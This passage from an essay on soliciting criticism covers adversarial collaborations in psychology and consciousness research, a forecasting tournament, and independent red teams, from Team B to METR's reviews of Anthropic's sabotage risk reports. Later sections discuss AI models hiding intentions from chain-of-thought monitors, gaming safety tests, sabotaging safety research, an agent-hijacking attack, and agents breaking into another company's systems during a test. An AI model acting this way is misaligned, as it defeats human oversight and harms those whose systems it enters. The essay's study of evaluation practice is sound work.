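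They still disagreed about the explanation. Hertwig thought the ambiguity of "and" explained the results of his follow-up well. Kahneman thought the other two experiments had conclusively ruled ambiguity out. He suggested that people who saw only one description had read it more carefully, and admitted that he had come up with this explanation after seeing the data. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes overcome the habit of judging by resemblance.

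Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the comparison with 1,032 people. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, which tracks replications of the study, they found the mistake again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. The page lists the outcome as mixed because they did not find the mistake for a second character, James.

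### The procedure compared with a contest

In the procedure that Mellers and her coauthors recommended, a scholar who is tempted to write a critique proposes joint research instead. The two sides may ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter. They agree on a first study and try to name results that would change their minds at least somewhat. They also say how they would interpret results that went against them, and the arbiter writes this down so that nobody can later misremember it. The record is useful even when everyone is honest, because people can sincerely misremember their earlier opinions, as Goethals and Reckman's students did.

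The opponents accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another. They agree to publish together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.

| Step | Sponsor-judged critique contest | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the critic** | Critics volunteer, and the sponsor decides which ones to reward | One opponent invites the other |
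| **Framing the question** | The sponsor | Both opponents, with the arbiter settling disputes |
| **Deciding what would count as success** | The sponsor, in its rules | Both opponents, before they see any data |
| **Judging** | The sponsor | Nobody; each side interprets the same results in print |
| **Keeping a record** | At most, the sponsor's starting credences and some reasons for its verdict | Each side's predictions and planned interpretations |
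| **Publishing** | The sponsor announces the winners | All the participants, in one article |

An adversarial collaboration helps a critic most at the start, when the two sides decide what question to study. Michael Plant thought GiveWell's contest rules excluded his institute's main argument, but all he could do was complain in the comments. As a partner in a joint study, he could have refused to begin until the question covered that argument. GiveWell could also have refused to broaden the question, and the study would then not have gone ahead.

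An adversarial collaboration can also include far fewer critics than a contest. Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions and could not have designed a joint study with every entrant. A contest is better for finding arguments the sponsor has never heard. Once the sponsor knows who its strongest opponent is, it has less need for another open call for essays.

### Testing two theories of consciousness

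Kahneman and Hertwig needed only questionnaires for their adversarial collaboration. The Cogitate Consortium used adversarial collaboration to address a much larger dispute, about how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience. It published its results in *Nature* as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

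According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the most important network is probably toward the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), a person becomes conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies information about it and broadcasts it widely. This process is called ignition, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to it.

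Proponents of both theories helped design the experiment. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's own history of the project, names Stanislas Dehaene as the proponent of GNWT, and Giulio Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch as the proponents of IIT. They and researchers who favored neither theory registered three sets of predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and what each outcome would mean. They published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023).

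The researchers showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and the faces and objects were shown from different angles. Participants watched for particular targets, but the analysis focused on the other pictures so that the results would reflect seeing a picture more than responding to it.

The researchers measured brain activity in three ways because no single method is both precise and complete. They scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which shows where activity occurs, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which tracks its timing. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. At least two laboratories collected each kind of data. For the two kinds of scan, the researchers used a third of the data to refine their analysis and tested the predictions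 on the rest.

The consortium kept the theories' proponents away from data collection and analysis to reduce bias. The separation was incomplete, since ARC-COGITATE also lists Boly as a leader of one of the three sites that recorded from patients' electrodes.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers find information about what a person sees? | Mostly in the back of the brain, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas for faces versus objects; almost only the back for the direction of a face |
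| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity continues in the back of the brain | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some continuing activity in the back; a prefrontal response at the start but not at the end |
| Which areas act in step? | Areas within the back of the brain, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialized for faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

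The first result was awkward for GNWT. Using the patients' electrodes, researchers could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy in the back of the brain and about 70% in the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50% in either region. Activity in the back of the brain also showed which way a face was turned. The prefrontal cortex showed only a trace of this, even though the participants had plainly seen which way the faces were turned. The trace appeared in only one of the three kinds of data, and the signal might have leaked from elsewhere.

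On the second question, 25 of 657 electrodes in the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was on screen. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the two-part response that GNWT predicted. The analysis was able to detect that response, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. The consortium judged that IIT had passed this test, although information about a face's direction faded after half a second.

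IIT did worst on the third question. The agreed measure showed that areas in the back of the brain synchronized only briefly. Results from a second measure, which the researchers had not registered for this purpose, fit GNWT better than IIT. But only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for IIT's prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

### How the two sides responded

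Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Oscar Ferrante told The New York Times (2025) that both theories were incomplete.

IIT's proponents counted the first two results in their favor and conceded that the third had not confirmed their prediction. They thought the small number of electrodes was quite possibly to blame, and that they might also have predicted the wrong frequency of brain activity. They also objected that the consortium had loosened the agreed rule for choosing which electrodes to analyze. The consortium had done so because it had too few electrodes, but it reported that a stricter choice gave similar results.

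The first result was weaker support for IIT than its proponents took it to be. The consortium had labeled that prediction non-critical for IIT, and its most distinctive part did little to distinguish IIT from GNWT. If the prefrontal cortex had added information about a picture, that would have counted against IIT. It added none, but GNWT also allowed for this, since the prefrontal cortex might broadcast information that other areas already held.

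The later review *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that GNWT's proponents, too, published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium had foreseen that either side could give up its claim about where consciousness arises in the brain but keep its theory's central mathematical or computational idea.

Agreeing on the test in advance limited what each side could say afterward. GNWT's proponents could hardly claim that their theory had never predicted a response when a picture disappeared, because they had registered that prediction. IIT's proponents had to admit a failure in writing. But both sides could still question how well the experiment had tested their predictions, and every departure from the plan gave them another reason to question it.

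It can also be reasonable to accept a failed prediction and keep believing the theory. Suppose a proponent is 95% sure of her theory. Before the experiment, she says there is an 80% chance of seeing a certain response if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The response doesn't appear, which is four times as likely if the theory is false, so her confidence should fall to about 83%. A neutral reader who started at 50% should fall to 20% from the same result.

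If she decides after the experiment that the chance of seeing the response was only 30% all along, her credence falls just one point, to about 94%. A written record can't stop her from saying this, but it lets everyone see that she has changed her account. In a critique contest, a judge can make the same adjustment privately while she reads an essay.

### Whether it was the right test

Some critics questioned whether the predictions could have decided the matter. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, thought the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each theory. According to The New York Times, he doubted that the project tested the theories meaningfully. Another paper, *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, calls all three predictions "quite peripheral" because they are about brain activity and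 depend on many assumptions besides the theories.

In *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023) had reported a similar experiment with pictures shown for different lengths of time. They too found lasting activity in visual areas, and a prefrontal response when a picture appeared but not when it disappeared. They pointed out that the two theories' predictions about duration did not conflict, because lasting activity in one area and brief activity in another could reflect different parts of the same experience.

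Opponents therefore have to check that their predictions exclude each other, which is harder than checking that they differ. Kahneman and Hertwig did this well in their first experiment by making opposite predictions about a single phrase. The predictions in Cogitate were mostly about different parts of the brain, so both theories could pass or both could fail.

An agreement between two sides also doesn't bind anyone else. After the consortium presented its first results in 2023, critics of IIT attacked the theory in an open letter, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth called an attempted "scientific excommunication." According to Scientific American, Koch thinks the Cogitate results inspired the letter, while Seth thinks it reflected wider tensions in the field.

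The proponents have kept working together. Koch and Tononi co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which describes a plan to test both theories in mice and non-human primates. Researchers can place many more electrodes in an animal's visual areas than they had in Cogitate's patients, so these experiments may show whether sparse coverage explains IIT's failure.

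Ferrante and colleagues also wanted a formal way to combine results from several predictions, because a theory can pass one test and fail another. A separate group's *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a plan to do this by registering the predictions of several theories and comparing them using Bayesian statistics.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

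People who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe decades from now can record their forecasts, exchange arguments and forecast again, though no laboratory experiment can settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did this with superforecasters and experts on the risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It paid participants for persuasive reasoning.

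Like a critique contest, the tournament rewarded people for changing minds, but participants had to persuade each other, and the institute recorded their forecasts before and after the discussion. A participant who found an argument convincing did not have to pay its author or cancel any grants, so she had less to lose by admitting it than a sponsor's judge would.

Even so, the superforecasters and the experts converged very little. This result is as hard to interpret as a contest without a winner. The arguments may have been weak, or the participants may have been too slow to accept good ones. They may also have disagreed about things that a few months of discussion couldn't settle, such as how often warnings about new technology have come true.

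Open Philanthropy nonetheless paid $75,000 for this "best recent challenge" to its views, 50% more than a first prize in its own contest. The superforecasters had been much less worried about AI than the experts, so the results gave Open Philanthropy, which was spending heavily to reduce the danger, a reason to reconsider. The Future Fund had planned to use superforecasters only as a check on its own verdicts.

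Open Philanthropy had a financial tie to the institute through the $6.3 million in grants. Schukraft wrote that this money was for three years of future research, and that none of Open Philanthropy's funding had gone specifically to the tournament. The grants came two months after the tournament ended, so they couldn't have influenced the forecasts directly. But the institute published its results after the grants, when it already had reason to want Open Philanthropy's approval.

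Open Philanthropy was praising a challenge to its own views, so the award probably does not reflect favoritism toward agreeable research. It does show that Open Philanthropy found this challenge more useful than any of the essays written to persuade its staff. One possible reason is that an essay gives one author's argument, while a tournament shows what many people believe after hearing arguments from both sides.

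The tournament also included short-range forecasts about AI. Other people can score these as the dates pass, so critics can be proved right without the sponsor's agreement. But a forecaster can be right about how quickly AI will improve and wrong about whether it will be dangerous, so accuracy on the first question is limited evidence of accuracy on the second.

### Finding the cruxes of a disagreement

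In March 2023, Schukraft told David Thorstad that Open Philanthropy was testing its thinking about AI risk through what he called an adversarial collaboration, as well as through its contest. He hoped that the two sides could agree on a list of cruxes, so that Open Philanthropy would know better how its credences should change as AI developed.

The Forecasting Research Institute later ran an adversarial collaboration between people concerned about AI risk and people skeptical of it. The project fits Schukraft's description and may well be the one he meant, but he did not name the institute or anyone else involved.

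An invented example shows the uses and limits of such a list. A concerned forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, and a skeptic puts it at 2%. They agree that it would matter if, by 2030, researchers caught an AI system secretly sabotaging safety research. The table shows what each expects.

| | Chance of seeing the sign | Credence in catastrophe if it appears | Credence if it doesn't |
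|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 50% | 45% | 15% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 11% | 1% |

Both sets of numbers are consistent with the rule that a person's expected future credence should equal her present one. The sign is a crux for the skeptic, whose credence would rise more than fivefold if it appeared. But its appearance would widen the gap between the two forecasters from 28 points to 34, even though both credences would rise. If the sign didn't appear, the gap would shrink to 14 points.

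They can also ask how much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about whether the sign will appear. If the concerned forecaster accepted the skeptic's 10% chance of seeing it but kept her other answers, her credence in catastrophe would fall from 30% to 18%, closing 12 points of the 28-point gap, or about 43%. If the skeptic instead accepted her 50% chance, his credence would rise only from 2% to 6%, closing about 14% of the gap.

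So two honest reports of the same conversation could differ widely on how important this crux was. The participants would have to choose a calculation beforehand, for the same reason that Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on their wording before collecting data. Under either calculation, more than half of the disagreement is about something else. The forecasters would probably find more of it by asking why the skeptic would still think a catastrophe unlikely after seeing the sign.

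### Cost, selection and funding

The Linda experiments were cheap, and participants in one earned a dollar each. Cogitate took seven years from its first planning meeting to publication in Nature, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and its paper has 41 authors. Open Philanthropy's contest took about six months from announcement to results. A funder that must make grants this year can't wait for a study as long as Cogitate, but it could still ask an opponent to help design a smaller one.

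Both sides also have to agree to take part. Mellers and her opponents hoped that scholars would one day feel obliged to accept an invitation to collaborate, but nobody is obliged to now. Someone who thinks speculation about AI is silly has little reason to spend weeks discussing it, whether in a contest or a collaboration. A sponsor can at least pay an invited opponent for her time, as it would for a commissioned review.

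People who agree to collaborate may also be unusually moderate, or at least unusually willing to accept the other side's methods. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about the word "and," but both thought an experiment with students could settle the question. A critic such as Phil Goetz, who thought the Future Fund's whole way of thinking was mistaken, might never agree with the fund on a test. A study limited to opponents who can agree on a test will tend to make the dispute look narrower than it is.

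The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Cogitate as the first in a series of adversarial collaborations. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) says the foundation hoped to weed out some of the many theories of consciousness. Those theories were other people's, whereas a grantmaker that funds a study of its own strategy has more at stake in the result, and the researchers may want another grant. Payment in advance would reduce this problem, as would an arbiter who holds the data and has the right to publish without the sponsor's consent.

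### The value of a mapped disagreement

Mellers and the two opponents judged a collaboration by whether it produced surprising results, useful discussion and new hypotheses to test, even if it did not end in agreement. Their own study did quite well by that standard. Kahneman proposed that distracting people who saw only one description would bring the mistake back. He expected that reading the descriptions aloud would reduce it when people also saw an unrelated group, as in the first experiment. He also suggested asking participants whether they took "and" to mean either group or only the overlap. These proposals were specific enough for a later researcher to test without guessing what the two men disagreed about.

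Knowing the source of a disagreement can help a funder in the same way. If a critic and a funder differ mainly about whether companies will notice dangerous behavior in AI systems before releasing them, the funder can pay for research on that. If they differ about how much weight to give people who aren't born yet, such research won't resolve the disagreement, and the funder can stop commissioning it for that purpose.

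But this defense is too generous if any failure to agree can count as a success. A useful map has to show people something they didn't know when they began, such as which observation would change each side's mind and by how much. It is also more useful if the evidence will arrive in time to affect decisions. A funder that must spend most of its money by 2030 gains little from learning that its dispute with a critic depends on what AI systems do in 2045.

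## Independent red teams

An adversarial collaboration can't start until both sides agree on a test. A sponsor that wants criticism sooner can appoint an independent red team to find faults in a plan or system. The team is outside the chain of command responsible for it. The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one group plays the enemy.

The UK Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre used to recommend independent red teams as an aid to decision-makers. The third edition of its *Red Teaming Handbook* focuses instead on a "red team mindset" that anyone with a problem to solve can adopt. According to the ministry's announcement, *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), the handbook's second part is for organizations considering a formal team, but formal teams are not the central theme.

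A red-team mindset is easy to adopt and may well improve a plan. It is less reassuring to an outsider who doubts the planners' honesty, because the same people are still checking their own work. Micah Zenko, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, told WBUR (2015) that the theme of his book *Red Team* was "you can't grade your own homework." Zenko accepts that an institution needs routines, since employees can't decide every morning how to work. But following those routines can also keep people from noticing a mistake.

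Two of Zenko's six principles for red teams are in tension: a team should be outside and objective while also being inside and aware, and the boss must support it. *Red Team*, a review of Zenko's book in Small Wars Journal, calls the boss's support probably the most important of the six. The review in NDU Press (2017) adds that a red team is useless when it serves as cover for a decision the boss has already made, or when its readers don't intend to listen. The team therefore depends on the goodwill of someone whose plan it may discredit.

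### The parts of independence

Because a team can be independent in some ways and not in others, it helps to ask five separate questions:

- Who selects the team? A sponsor can pick people who will probably approve of its work without telling any of them what to write.
- Who pays it? A team that hopes for another contract has a reason to be gentle.
- What may it see? Access includes documents, data and systems, but also enough time, and permission to talk to staff whom no manager has chosen.
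- Who may edit or block its report?
- Who must answer it? If nobody has to reply, a sponsor can receive an accurate report and do nothing.

A sponsor's right to edit a report can do more damage than the right to block it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has a serious fault. A red team would find the fault 80% of the time if it exists, and would never report one that doesn't. If the sponsor has no control over the report, a clean report should lower the reader's estimate to about 8%. If the sponsor can block bad reports, but everyone knows that a review took place, a clean report should lower the estimate by the same amount, and a missing report reveals the fault. But if the sponsor can secretly delete the finding and always would, every report comes out clean, and the reader's estimate should stay at 30%.

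### Demonstrations and arguments

When a red team makes a system fail, the failure doesn't depend on the sponsor's opinion. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. If an outsider finds a way to log in to a stranger's account, the company may dispute how serious the flaw is or how much to pay, but its engineers can repeat the steps and see that it works.

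OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out computer tasks for its user. At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An essay about the two flaws might not have impressed a contest judge, since the testers themselves doubted that the flaws mattered until they had a working attack.

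METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies dangers from advanced AI, produces both demonstrations and arguments. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in October 2026. METR also reviews companies' written arguments that their models are safe, and in those reviews it usually has no system to attack.

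A critic can show that someone has misclassified a study, as McGuire did with GiveWell's deworming estimate, but can't run a test that proves Beckstead's 15% credence in catastrophe wrong. A worldview consists largely of judgments about what the evidence means, and if an independent team rejects those judgments, somebody still has to decide whether the team is right.

### Team B

The US government faced this problem in 1976, when it asked outside skeptics to review its estimates of Soviet military strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had earlier proposed giving outside experts the same highly classified data as the government's analysts, to see whether they would reach different conclusions. CIA director William Colby refused. According to *Team B*, an encyclopedia article, he found it hard to imagine how an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than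 the intelligence agencies. But in 1976, an election year, President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right wing of his party (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The board repeated its proposal that April, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

Three outside panels studied Soviet air defenses, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third panel, which the Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel argued that government analysts had underestimated Soviet ambitions and that Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war.

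The panel had excellent access, reported in its own name, and influenced policy. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes a critic who called the Team B reports the intellectual foundation of the "window of vulnerability." Supporters of a military buildup used this phrase for a period when, they feared, Soviet missiles could destroy most American ones in a surprise attack.

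Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet military policy, reviewed the declassified records and wrote that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms... proved to be wrong." The panel had described the Soviet economy as large and growing, and had expected it to pay for a rapid military expansion. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a Soviet high command that wanted to avoid nuclear war under any circumstances. A 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study had found that Moscow could not win such a war even if it struck first. William Burr of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concluded that Team B had been wrong about the Soviet danger. He thought the government's own analysts had misunderstood Soviet thinking too.

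Team B's criticism of how those analysts worked was better founded. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a declassified memo that draws on a review of estimates going back to 1960, supports much of it. The memo agrees that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. But it also argues that Team B documented its case poorly, and that the charge of consistent underestimation was far too simple.

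The Senate Intelligence Committee later investigated the exercise but did not try to decide whose estimates were correct. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, calls outside review legitimate and says Team B made some valid points, especially on technical questions. It also faults the advisory board and the CIA director for setting up the exercise so that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion.

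So the panel was independent of the CIA but shared the outlook that had led the board to ask for it. Besides criticizing the CIA's forecast, its members made their own, which needed outside criticism just as much. The argument about the exercise has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report with an introduction arguing that some of the analytical mistakes Team B identified persist today.

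### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic assessed whether two of its Claude AI models might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. It judged the risk of such sabotage to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR, and presented it as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy.

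METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in detail how the two organizations worked together. The official review began on August 20 and ended with publication on October 28. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier safety assessments, and the evidence behind a previous decision about how dangerous one model was. Staff at both organizations could discuss these materials in a shared Slack channel.

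METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor its reasoning will see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which no outsider could have discovered from the published text. It then revised parts of its report.

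To check whether the company's answers were true, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was largely consistent with the answers. The procedure was good, but one interview is weak evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up computing between models.

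METR agreed with the report's main conclusion. It classed an objection as "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim, and as "critical" if it was likely to change that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The final version had 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical objections, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems that METR pointed out.

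Anthropic had argued that a model could hardly plan to hide its motives without writing some of the plan down. METR replied that a model might hide them instinctively, without any written reasoning that would reveal it. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that its safety tests would still work if the model recognized them as tests. METR's other significant objection was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train later models. METR said the possibility of hidden, instinctive reasoning slightly reduced its confidence, but it still considered the risk low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

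A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. The two sides had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would look just for confidential information. Anthropic asked for no changes, and METR wrote that the process had not affected its conclusions or tone. METR found the redactions in Anthropic's own report reasonable. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers have to take METR's word for how well those answers supported the conclusion.

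METR accepts no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research* page, although AI companies provide access to their models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a company could still withdraw the access, which METR needs for much of its other research.

METR was harsher in its next reviews. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI models automating research. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no when summarizing a staff survey. METR still agreed with the claim because of evidence from elsewhere. It published its original review alongside an updated one that covered Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see its original objections. The Future Fund's threshold prizes would have paid nothing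 for such a review because it did not change the conclusion.

### Outside evaluators in late 2026

METR has gained more freedom to publish over time. When it tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it asked people not to call that work an audit. The companies in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve the report's publication, though METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability."

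Public pressure increased after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access." At the end of the month, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

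The accord leaves most of the five questions to the companies. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how the evaluators would be funded, how much access they would have, or who they would report to. Illinois is due to require annual audits from 2028. A legal duty prevents a company from dropping audits after an embarrassing one, but the audits' independence will also depend on who chooses the auditors and what they may publish.

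Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced more specific terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* covers the arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed on November 16 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's 2025 review with its new position at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

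| | METR's 2025 review | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Apollo at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the team** | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| **Who pays** | METR accepts no payment | METR accepts no payment | Unclear from published accounts |
| **What it may see** | Unredacted report, some internal evidence, volunteers for interviews | About as much as Anthropic's own risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
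| **Who may edit or block** | Anthropic reviews the text before publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| **Who must answer** | No stated duty, though Anthropic revised its report | No reported duty | No reported duty |

Anthropic's new terms are a large improvement on those of 2025. Six METR employees have company computers and office space, and most staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague. Anthropic likened the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic chose its examiner. The company says an evaluator should have expertise, economic and operational independence, sufficient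 access, and freedom to publish. It could usefully add a requirement that the company respond to the evaluator's findings.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs permission to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

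OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked like contract work. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

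Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both statements.

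Permission to interview people is little use if they are afraid to talk. Earlier that fall OpenAI had fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account.

Time limits access too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. It had so much material to examine that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

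Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes separating evaluators from the companies they assess by having AI companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then punish an evaluator by ending its contract. But the industry would still supply the money, and a company could still refuse evaluators access.

### When the framework is in dispute

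A red team works on the question its sponsor gives it. METR examined nine ways Anthropic thought sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, and suggested that Anthropic had paid too little attention to AI systems steering safety research. METR could improve the list, but the argument that nobody should build such models was outside the review's scope. Similarly, if the Future Fund had hired a team to check its 15% estimate, that team would have had little reason to ask whether AI was the right cause to fund.

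A sponsor can ask a red team to attack its whole framework, but then the team loses its main advantage because it has no system to break. It becomes a small panel of critics with unusually good access, and the sponsor has to judge the team's arguments as it would an essay. The leader's support is also hardest to get in this case, because a leader who welcomes a list of flaws in a plan may not welcome an argument that the organization shouldn't exist.

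A contest can attract many more critics than a red team, and it lets them choose what to attack within its rules. Apollo's six people will spend a combined 24 months at OpenAI. At an assumed $15,000 per person per month, that costs $360,000, while Open Philanthropy attracted 135 submissions with $225,000 in prizes. The contest was cheap partly because most entrants worked for nothing. If each of the 129 entries that won no prize took 30 hours, entrants donated almost 3,900 hours.

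A sponsor also needs some idea of where it might be wrong before it can hire the right red team. A company worried about sabotage will look for AI safety specialists, and would probably not think to ask economists what interest rates imply about when AGI will arrive. The contest let Halperin, Mazlish and Chow make that argument to Open Philanthropy even though no one there had thought to ask for it.

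A sponsor can run a contest and then appoint a red team to investigate the most important objections. For GiveWell's water program, such a team could have asked for the charity's field data and permission to visit some of the households, neither of which any contest entrant had.
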